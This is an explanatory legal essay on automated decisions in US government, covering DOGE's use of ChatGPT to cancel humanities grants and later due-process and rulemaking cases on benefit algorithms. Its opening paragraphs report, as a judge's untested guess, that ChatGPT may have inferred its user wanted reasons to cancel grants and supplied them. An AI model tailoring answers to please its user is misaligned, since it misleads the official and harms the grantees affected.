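These answers are absurd as reasons to cancel a grant, but the wording of the question made them likely. Most work in the humanities has something to do with culture, identity or access, and the words "at all" meant that almost any connection counted. The whaling museum had used the word "inclusive" in its own description. McMahon also thought it would be unsurprising if ChatGPT had inferred that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Nobody seems to have tested this guess, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No". It answered "No" for a program of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas, because the program "focuses on veterans", but "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans.

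ChatGPT did not reliably follow the formatting instructions either. Its answer about the plastics project ran well past the 120-character limit. The answer also included the phrase "this description", which Fox had told it not to use, according to the fuller version of the prompt quoted by the American Council of Learned Societies. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list.

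Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to produce a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. A "Yes" from ChatGPT was enough to put a grant on the list. He and Cavanaugh then went through roughly 400 more Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked, and treated them as wasteful unless they matched the new administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, largely archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

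### The acting chairman's part

Nobody told Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman at the time, that Fox had used ChatGPT. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate way to identify grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of ChatGPT's explanations, he agreed that several made no sense. One concerned a project to digitise old anatomical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. ChatGPT had written that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said this description mischaracterised the grant.

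McDonald had tried to save some of the projects. On April 1, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling funding where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. He conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before that email, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and that he and Fox had said this to hurry McDonald along.

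DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom, and sent them from an email account outside the NEH. McDonald had allowed them to use his name but did not approve each cancellation. One version of the notice told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. A recipient whose book on Roman law had been found to be about DEI would not have known from it that there was such a finding to contest.

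The NEH's chief information officer apologised to one group of grantees and said that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening". The director of research programs told other grantees that DOGE had terminated their fellowships and that "this was not an agency decision".

### From 27 documents to 3,700

When the grantees sued, the government filed an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. None explained how the grants were chosen, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025, Judge McMahon held that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed the plaintiffs to gather further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents and a log of those it was withholding as privileged. She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith at first and had misrepresented the record to her as complete.

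In an earlier ruling in 2025, the judge had temporarily blocked the cancellations on free speech grounds, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. At that point she knew almost nothing about DOGE's role. The emails, spreadsheets and testimony later led her to decide that claim in their favour.

Fox had worked in a spreadsheet, and one of its tabs held the descriptions and ChatGPT's answers, so the court could compare them line by line. If he had typed the same questions into a chat window and saved only a list of names, the plaintiffs might have been able to prove that he used ChatGPT but not what answer he got about any particular grant. Other evidence disappeared. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of the plaintiffs asked for sanctions. The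 judge refused, because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

### What the court held

McMahon declared the mass termination unlawful because it violated the First Amendment and the equal protection guarantee that courts read into the Fifth Amendment, and because the DOGE officials who carried it out had no statutory authority to do so.

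The judge held that the First Amendment bars an administration from withdrawing existing grants because it dislikes the viewpoint it sees in them or associates them with the previous president. It did not matter whether a grant was actually related to DEI, because DOGE acted on the belief that it was. A new administration may still set its own priorities for future grants, within the limits of the NEH's statute.

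The equal protection holding rested on how the government sorted the grants. Fox's search terms named particular groups, and many of ChatGPT's explanations cited only the race, religion or sex of a project's subjects. Fox defended several of these explanations under oath. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873, counted as DEI because it focused "on a singular race". The government must meet a very demanding test to classify by race, and the judge found that it had barely tried to do so. She added that the cancellations would have failed even the most lenient test, because a grant's connection with a minority group has no bearing on whether it is wasteful.

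On authority, the judge relied on an old and narrow type of claim, called *ultra vires*, that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. Congress had given power over NEH grants to the chairperson and none to DOGE. The president's executive orders left grant decisions to the heads of agencies, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". The government therefore had to argue that McDonald had made the decisions and DOGE had only advised him.

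McDonald supported that account and testified that he "was the final decider". The judge did not believe him. DOGE had overruled his advice, he had written in an email that the decision was Fox's, and he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. She called his signature "a fig leaf". The objection was that DOGE had by then taken the decision itself from him, and not simply that somebody else had typed his signature, since officials often let staff sign for them.

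McMahon's reasoning goes further than *Arthrex* or *Consumers' Research* because she looked at who had actually been in control, even though McDonald could on paper have refused at any time. She did not discuss the *Morgan* cases, but the usual objection to questioning an official about a decision was weaker here anyway, because the government was relying on McDonald's testimony and the emails recorded who had told whom what to do. Ruth might have a similar argument if her examiner thought her claim was sound but could not change the result because the system locked it or a contractor's staff rejected every correction. The comparison would be much weaker if the examiner had real power to change the result but never bothered to use it.

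### Who made the classifications

The government also argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT and not from the government. McMahon rejected this argument. She held that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. She described ChatGPT as "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

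The reasoning would apply to other software, and it removes a defence that agencies might otherwise have tried. It does not require agencies to have a person review AI output. The judge used the lack of review as evidence that DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's answers as its own. Even if Fox had carefully read all 1,162 applications, he would still have violated the First Amendment by cancelling the same grants for the same reasons.

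The grants that people classified by hand are good evidence of this. NEH staff, without using ChatGPT, had rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the rural Midwest "high" for DEI. DOGE cancelled that grant too, and the judgment covers it, as well as the grants that neither a person nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI.

The decision leaves much open if the facts change slightly. If McDonald had run the prompt himself and freely chosen what to cancel, the claim about DOGE's authority would not have arisen, but the constitutional claims would have remained. If an authorised official had instead asked a neutral question, such as which recipients had failed to file their financial reports, and signed the resulting list without reading it, none of the three holdings would clearly apply. A recipient the software had listed by mistake would then have to rely on the NEH's statute, its grant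 regulations or the APA.

The plaintiffs brought APA claims, including one that the government had acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one. The judge did not decide these claims because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear such claims about grants (a later section covers that dispute), and the plaintiffs could get the relief they wanted without them. She also left open whether DOGE is an "agency" under the APA. Her criticism of the prompt and the short descriptions suggests how she might have ruled, but no court has held in this case that the prompt or the descriptions made the decision arbitrary.

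The order bars the government from giving any effect to the cancellations and from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. It applies to all the affected recipients because the judge let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of the whole group. It does not require the government to pay the money immediately, and the NEH may still act against a particular grant on lawful grounds specific to that grant.

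### The appeal

The case has since gone to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. According to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, the court is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

The government has weak facts on the First Amendment, since it admitted that it cancelled grants because it thought they promoted DEI. It has stronger arguments on authority. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that this type of claim requires a breach of a specific statutory prohibition, whereas McMahon relied mainly on DOGE's lack of any power over the grants. She also decided without a trial that McDonald's account of his own role could not be true. A judge may do that only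 if no reasonable person could believe the testimony, and the appeals court might think that the question needed a trial. If it disagreed with her only on authority, the cancellations would still be void under her constitutional holdings, but the part of the judgment about who must decide would be overturned.

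## The right to be heard before or after an automated decision

If an official cuts off an allowance that Ruth already receives and never asks for her side, due process applies even if the official had the authority, a lawful reason and a complete record. The Fifth Amendment imposes due process on federal agencies and the Fourteenth imposes it on states. Judges apply much the same test to both, so state cases about Medicaid budgets, unemployment pay and teachers' jobs are good evidence of how courts would treat federal software.

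Due process protects a benefit only if it counts as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a person must have a legitimate claim of entitlement to the benefit under some law, rule or contract, not just a hope of receiving it. A pension qualifies if a statute promises it to everyone who meets certain conditions, but a research grant that officials may award or refuse as they like generally does not. An allowance that someone already receives under such a statute would also qualify. The Supreme Court has not decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection, although several federal appeals courts have said they do where the statute gives officials no discretion to refuse a qualified person.

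### Welfare in New York, disability pay in Virginia

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), its most generous decision on hearings, the Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments, a process that already involved a good deal of human review. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility discussed the doubts with the recipient before recommending termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the decision, and could include a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped. Only then could the recipient get a full hearing before an independent state officer.

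The Court held, five to three, that this violated due process because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. Many could not write well enough to argue on paper, and a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on until the later hearing. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs.

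Before welfare stops, the agency must give timely notice detailing its reasons. It must let the recipient present evidence orally, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though it need not pay for one. The decision must rest on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and the decision-maker should give reasons. The decision-maker must be impartial and not have taken part in the decision under review. The justices plainly had a person in mind, but they did not have to decide whether software could fill the role. Even if it could, an agency that used the same model to reject claims and decide appeals would have trouble meeting the requirement that the decision-maker not have taken part in the original decision.

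Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it did not owe and could seldom get the money back. Six years later, the Court gave such costs more weight. George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively concluded that he was no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped that summer without a hearing.

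In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that the safeguards would cost.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It thought a written exchange was enough before disability benefits stopped, with a full hearing later, because the benefits did not depend on financial need and medical evidence could be judged well from written reports. It accepted that a final decision could take more than a year. Justice William Brennan, who had written *Goldberg*, pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his house and furniture, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

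Parts of the opinion favour agencies that use software. Judges must assess the risk of error across cases generally, not in rare exceptions, so an agency whose tool is accurate on average has an advantage even over a claimant whose case the tool handles badly. Judges must also give substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures are fair. Ruth would have a stronger claim to an early hearing if her allowance depended on need, as welfare did in *Goldberg*.

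### The three factors with invented numbers

In this invented example, a tool handles 100,000 claims and rejects 10,000 of them, 3,000 wrongly. Human review costs $60 a case and catches two thirds of the wrongful rejections. Of the rejected claimants, 1,000 would appeal, including 300 who were wrongly rejected.

| Which cases a person reviews | Total cost | Errors corrected | Wrongful rejections left | Cost per error corrected |
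|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, before the decision | $6,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| Every rejection, before it takes effect | $600,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $300 |
| Only rejections that claimants appeal | $60,000 | 200 | 2,800 | $300 |

Reviewing the 90,000 approved claims as well costs another $5.4 million and helps no claimant, since none of those people lost anything. It might find payments to people who do not qualify, but that is the government's concern, not the claimant's. Requiring human review of every rejection before it takes effect therefore fits the second and third factors much better than requiring human review of every decision.

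Appeals cost the same per corrected error but leave 2,800 people without money they are owed. They also understate the tool's error rate. The agency would see 200 reversals, which is 20 percent of appeals or 2 percent of rejections, although 30 percent of its rejections were wrong. The parties in *Mathews* similarly disputed reversal rates, which ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent depending on what they counted. The Court considered the figures relevant but not controlling.

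Judges weigh the factors by impression instead of doing this arithmetic. In *Mathews*, the parties' estimates of cost varied widely, and the Court said only that the additional cost "would not be insubstantial". Judges also give considerable weight to how badly the person needs the money, which the table omits.

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho uses Medicaid money to help adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state set each person's yearly budget. A contractor's assessor visited the person, spoke to a guardian or relative, and recorded the person's needs on a form of about six pages. Software then calculated a budget from the answers. For one participant, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added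 $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments. It then put the total in a notice.

When Idaho cut participants' budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. The state called its reasons "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represented the participants. The trial court blocked the cuts, and in 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that participants could not prepare a defence without knowing why their budgets were cut.

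The participants' lawyers then examined the tool. Idaho had started with 3,512 records to build it, but errors and gaps left only 733 usable. Officials estimated that the tool gave too little to as many as 10 or 15 percent of the program's roughly 3,600 participants. They knew that it needed recalibrating every year but had not recalibrated it. The state had also abolished reconsideration, a step in which a person reviewed the tool's figure. While that step existed, 62 percent of reconsidered budgets went up. This does not mean that 62 percent of all budgets were wrong, since people whose budgets seemed too low had the most reason to ask for reconsideration.

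The assessor supplied the inputs, a care manager approved each spending plan, and a hearing officer heard appeals, but none of them could override the budget. Two program managers could raise it, but only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the department had defined. When they refused an increase, they did not tell participants why. Participants could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at their hearings because the publisher objected to copying.

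Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool's unreliability and the state's handling of appeals each violated due process. He ordered the state to prepare plans to test the tool regularly, define "health and safety", let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet, and find each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He did not order the state to bring back reconsideration. The main defect was the lack of explanation. The remaining human judgment was also weak, because most of the people involved could not change the figure and the two who could had no written standard.

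The parties settled, and Idaho promised a new tool. It missed a court deadline of June 2022, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) Winmill held the department in civil contempt. The problem arose partly because the publisher of the replacement assessment refused to let participants see its user's manual. When Winmill ruled that participants must be able to see it in some instances, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. He accepted that nobody had foreseen this when the state chose the product, but he held the department in contempt mainly because it had postponed the new tool without asking him for more time.

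The sanction was modest, covering one year of the participants' lawyers' fees for monitoring the settlement. Winmill, who had presided over the case for thirteen years by then, wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". When the ACLU of Idaho updated its page in November 2025, it reported that there was still no fair new system. In the meantime, the settlement allowed participants to return to their budgets from before the disputed tool if those were higher. An agency that buys an assessment would do well to agree with the vendor beforehand on what it may show the people it assesses.

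### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan left less of the decision to people than Idaho did. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, decide that claimants had committed it and assess penalties. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, decided by the Michigan Supreme Court in 2022, the plaintiffs alleged that the agency sent questionnaires only to claimants' online accounts, which many no longer checked after their benefits ended, and that the questionnaires did not explain why it suspected them.

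Grant Bauserman collected benefits until March 2014. That December, the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it reviewed what he had sent, found that he had done nothing wrong and later returned the money.

Published error rates for MiDAS differ because the state reviewed the cases in batches. The best-known figure, 93 percent, came from an early review of 22,427 computer-made findings, as The Guardian reported. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* gives a later and fuller count of 40,195 findings made by algorithm alone, 85 percent of which were wrong, and another 22,589 in which staff had some part. A report in the AI Incident Database puts the errors in both groups together at about 44,000, which leaves roughly 10,000 wrong findings,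 or 44 percent, among the cases with human involvement. About 40,000 people faced false accusations, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of automated ones, but nearly half of them were still wrong. The comparison is rough because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. An interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests one reason for the staff errors. The agency had overturned 47.5 percent of the staff-involved findings it had reviewed, and in 72 percent of those reversals it had originally averaged quarterly wage information. Averaging can make someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appear to have done both at once, and an employee who checks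 the case using the same average will make the same mistake.

If the plaintiffs' account is right, the cases that MiDAS decided alone lacked notice, explanation and human judgment. No trial tested that account. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court assumed the allegations were true and held, four to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their due process rights under the Michigan constitution and no other adequate remedy exists. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept the test Michigan's lower courts already used and denied damages under it. Ruth could not use this ruling against a federal agency. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officials for damages for allegedly cutting off their disability benefits without due process.

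Michigan settled for $20 million that October. An earlier ruling had reduced the number of people eligible by limiting the case to those from whom the agency first collected money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). The agency had stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in late summer 2015.

Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that another Michigan department began using AI in 2026 to help staff check food aid cases line by line before money goes out. An employee is still involved in these decisions. If a check leads the department to cut someone's food aid, the department must give that person notice and a chance to be heard, whether an employee or the AI found the discrepancy.

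### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS that estimated how much each teacher had added to students' test results. The district could use low scores as a reason to end a teacher's employment. Officials made those decisions, and teachers had notice that the scores counted against them, but they had no way to check the scores. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not verify the results. The district also resisted correcting individual mistakes because changing one teacher's score could alter the scores of others.

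In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. He did not think due process entitled the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. He reasoned that if an agency cannot both keep an algorithm secret and treat people fairly, the remedy is to stop using it for such decisions. The district settled before trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal fees.

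The defect in Houston, as in Idaho, was the lack of an explanation. A principal who can see only the final score can do little to explain it. The Houston ruling has limited weight as precedent because a trial judge decided only that the claim was strong enough to continue.

### The argument over a right to a human decision

None of these courts ordered that a person make the first decision. As of December 2026, no court appears to have held that due process guarantees a right to a human decision as such. Judge McMahon's May 2026 ruling on the humanities grants rested on other grounds. Scholars disagree about whether such a right should exist.

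Citron's *Technological Due Process* drew on a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. Hearings, like the single lawsuits that Engstrom and Ho criticise, seldom expose such faults. She argued that the usual *Mathews* balancing adds to the problem, because paying an expert to examine the code looks absurdly expensive compared with one person's benefits. A court should count everyone the fault affects. In the invented example, suppose a single coding mistake caused 1,500 of the 3,000 wrongful rejections and an expert could find and fix it for $150,000. No judge would order that for Ruth's claim alone, but it works out at $100 per error, a third of the price of human review.

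Citron also opposed automating decisions that call for discretion, and proposed training hearing officers about automation bias, people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. But she did not call for human involvement in every case.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejected a general right to have a person make the decision. He examined the likely justifications, including accuracy, a chance to participate and an explanation of the decision, and found that none reliably favours people over machines. Like Coglianese and Lai, he pointed to the failings of officials, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. A machine can sometimes do better, and its designers can include a way for people to submit evidence. Huq instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would focus on whether the system is accurate and free of unlawful bias.

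The Michigan cases that involved staff support his doubts about people. The Idaho case supports his emphasis on calibration, since Winmill ordered testing and did not restore human reconsideration. But it also shows how hard the right would be to use. The state had never checked how many people its tool shortchanged, and the participants' lawyers had accrued $400,234.26 in fees by the time they proved it was unreliable. Ruth can tell an examiner on the telephone that her surgeon's letter is missing from the file, but she cannot test a model's calibration.

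In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to face judgment, which a machine never can be, however accurate. This is a powerful argument for keeping human jurors in criminal trials. It seems weaker for a claims examiner with 10,000 files, because people mostly want those decisions to be correct and quick.

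In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban focused on the right to challenge a decision, which they distinguished from a right to have a person make it. Their approach is closest to the case law. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* already had human decision-makers and wanted a chance to answer them, and the Houston teachers needed a way to check their scores.

Even a full hearing has limits. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) that an agency may settle some general questions by rule and need not reopen them for each claimant. An agency may try to defend its software in the same way, but that argument depends on whether it made the rule properly, which Arkansas failed to do with its home-care algorithm.

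## When the software itself works as a rule

If Ruth's agency sets its software to reject every claim that scores below 50, the officials who choose that cutoff decide thousands of cases at once, including those of people who have not yet applied. The APA defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. A cutoff can fit that definition even if it appears only in a settings file. Section 553 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take and consider public comments, and explain the final rule, so people can object to the cutoff before the agency uses it on anyone.

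Many benefit formulas are not subject to this requirement because Section 553 exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". Ruth's program would therefore need notice and comment only if another law or the agency's own regulations required it. Congress has required such procedures for Social Security and Medicare. The Department of Health and Human Services waived the exemption in 1971 but reclaimed it in March 2025, so a scoring formula in one of its grant programs may no longer need public notice.

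### Binding rules and internal guidance

Section 553 also exempts general statements of policy, which tell staff and the public how an agency expects to use its discretion. Agencies often defend a formula as this kind of guidance. To qualify, a policy statement must have no present binding effect and must genuinely leave officials free to decide otherwise. The D.C. Circuit set out this test and applied it to a computer model in *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988).

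McLouth had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take sludge from its Michigan plant off the list of hazardous wastes. The EPA refused after using a model to predict how much lead and cadmium would reach groundwater, with worst-case assumptions instead of conditions at the actual disposal site. The agency told the court that the model was just one of many tools, but the judges gave more weight to how the EPA had used it. In about 100 final decisions, the agency had rejected the model's predictions four times. Three of those cases involved faulty input data, and in the fourth the company had to test every batch of waste with the same model. The EPA had also told another steel company that it would no longer consider criticism of the model's parameters.

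The court held that the model was a binding rule because it conclusively settled one of the questions on which the decision depended, even though the EPA might consider other factors. McLouth did not have to prove that its comments would have changed anything. The court sent the case back, and the EPA could keep using the model without notice and comment only if the agency stayed open to challenges to the model itself in every case.

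Suppose Congress has made section 553 apply to Ruth's program, and the agency gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. In an internal memo, the agency tells staff what to do when a claim's score reaches 80.

| What happens at a score of 80 | Likely status under *McLouth* |
|---|---|
| The system denies the claim | Binding rule |
| An examiner must deny the claim unless the input data are wrong | Binding rule |
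| An examiner weighs the score with other evidence, and the claimant can argue that the model is unreliable | Policy statement, if examiners really do depart from the score |
| Investigators open the file sooner, but payment continues and the score plays no part in the decision | Probably internal procedure or policy |

The second version fails even though a person reviews every case. If examiners clear 400 of 10,000 flagged claims, each because the software confused two people with the same name, the agency has corrected some inputs but hasn't questioned the cutoff.

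The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that studies administrative procedure, is slightly more permissive, though its recommendations are advisory. Recommendation 2017-5, on policy statements, accepts that an agency may require lower-level staff to follow a policy statement if officials above them can depart from it and the people affected have a fair opportunity to argue for another approach. Ruth's examiner could therefore have to follow the cutoff, as long as Ruth has a fair opportunity to make her case to an official who can depart from it.

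Retraining makes the test harder to apply. A new version of the model may flag different people even if the cutoff stays at 80. The Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must use the same procedure to amend a rule as it used to issue the rule. The agency could reasonably put the method, the data sources, the maximum error rate and the retraining schedule in its proposed rule, then argue that later versions only carry out the rule. Courts do not seem to have decided whether that is enough.

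### Social Security's grid

Even after notice and comment, an agency may not settle everything in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) concerned a set of tables, known as the grid, that Social Security adopted in 1978. Until then, vocational experts had testified at hearings about whether there were jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The grid combines physical ability, age, education and work experience. If a claimant matches one of its rules, that rule determines whether enough suitable jobs exist in the national economy.

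Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, lost her disability claim under the grid. An appeals court wanted the agency to name specific jobs she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the number and types of jobs in the country are the same for every claimant, and the agency could determine them as fairly in one rulemaking as in each hearing. The agency received about 2.3 million disability claims in 1981. It still had to decide each claimant's own abilities on evidence at a hearing. The regulations also let claimants show that the grid did not describe them accurately, and barred judges from applying its age categories mechanically in borderline cases.

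Campbell's own hearing still went badly. The grid counted her as fit for "light work", which meant sometimes lifting up to 20 pounds. One doctor had written that she could return to light-duty work but had not explained what that meant, and another had written that she could lift only 10 pounds. Justice Brennan pointed out in a concurring opinion that she told the judge her doctor had warned her not to lift weights, and the judge never asked how much she could lift. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, partly because of emotional problems that the first judge had not explored. The Court upheld the grid but did not decide whether the judge had asked enough, because she had not raised that point in the lower court.

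Ruth's agency could use *Campbell* to defend a properly adopted table of the jobs open to people who can lift 20 pounds. The case gives much less support to a score that predicts whether Ruth herself can work, because the Court left that part of the decision to a hearing. A vendor may well combine the two questions in one number, and then neither Ruth nor a judge can tell which part of it the agency was entitled to settle by rule.

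### Home care in Arkansas

For about seventeen years, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgment to decide how many hours of home care each disabled Medicaid recipient needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a 286-question assessment, but software then placed the person in one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The nurse could not change the tier.

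Seven recipients sued. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19, and testified that she had gone without food and stayed in soiled clothing. The seven plaintiffs alleged that their own hours had fallen by 43 percent on average. Across the whole program, according to their brief, hours fell for 47 percent of recipients and rose for 43 percent.

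In 2015 the state had published a notice describing the merger of two programs and a pay rise for personal care from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour. The notice didn't mention the algorithm, which appeared only in the accompanying 242-page packet. A later letter told recipients, "You will continue to receive the same services". The EPA had similarly described its model in the body of a notice whose summary mentioned only six companies' petitions. The D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency may not introduce a rule "in this crabwise fashion".

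The Arkansas court applied the state's administrative procedure act, so its decision does not bind federal agencies. It upheld a temporary order that protected the seven plaintiffs, because they were likely to show that the notice was defective. It did not decide whether the algorithm was accurate or whether nurses should have the power to override it.

The trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm in May 2018 until it adopted it properly. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the state had an emergency rule approved within the week. Griffen held the department in contempt, but Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) reports that the state supreme court reversed the contempt order because the emergency rule, which used the same method, was valid. It also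 reports that the department then adopted a further rule by the proper procedure and the injunction ended. A court win based on missing notice can be short-lived if the agency still wants to use the formula.

Public commenters would also have missed some of the algorithm's faults. Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that the lawsuit uncovered coding mistakes in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. They could have objected to the proposed rule's 23 fixed tiers, but would have needed the code or test cases to find a coding error.

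### Release decisions in New York

An agency may also adopt a binding policy without writing it down. Immigration law lets ICE release many of the people it arrests, with or without bond, while their cases proceed, and requires officers to consider each person individually. In 2013 ICE began using a risk-assessment tool that could recommend detention, release on bond or release without bond, or refer the decision to a supervisor. Plaintiffs in New York alleged that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in 2017, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation.

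The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020) sets out the figures for ICE's New York office:

| | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | about 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | about 13% | under 0.1% |
| Cases the tool rated low in risk and danger: detained without bond | about 53% | over 96% |

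ICE denied having a no-release policy, arguing that a supervisor made the final decision in every case and that officers were departing from the tool's recommendations more often than before. Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that neither point explained why releases had fallen so sharply. ICE also said that most of the people it arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges, but it did not claim that this had changed in 2017. Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. He compared the figures with earlier cases, including *McLouth* and one in which a federal agency had departed from its schedule of fines in at most 8 of more than 300 cases.

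His preliminary injunction barred the New York office from treating people more strictly than it had before June 6, 2017. It did not ban the tool or rule on its design. He also observed that a no-release policy was inconsistent with the statute and regulations, "at least without notice-and-comment rule making". That remark offers agencies little encouragement, because a regulation cannot override a statute that requires individual decisions.

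The government appealed and then withdrew its appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The 2022 settlement required officers to document a release assessment for everyone it covered. In 2025 Hellerstein found that ICE was violating the settlement. Officers had the power to release people and a form for explaining their decisions, but Newsday reported that from March 2022 to February 2025 ICE released 0.8 percent of people and set bond for 0.4 percent, which was no real improvement. Hellerstein ordered a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance, according to *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* by The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case. A similar injunction would be harder to win today, because the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez* (2022) that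 lower courts cannot issue class-wide injunctions against the way the government operates these detention provisions.

### Sorting comments with software

Agencies also use AI in rulemaking. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments, roughly those that raise a point that could change the rule if correct. Missing one can put the rule at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), commenters had asked whether the emission limits in the EPA's air pollution plan for 23 states would still make sense if some of those states dropped out. The Court put the plan on hold because the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer.

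The number of comments on each side does not decide the matter, and many of the comments may be fake. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of the net neutrality rules were fake. One college student submitted 7.7 million of them, using software to generate names and addresses.

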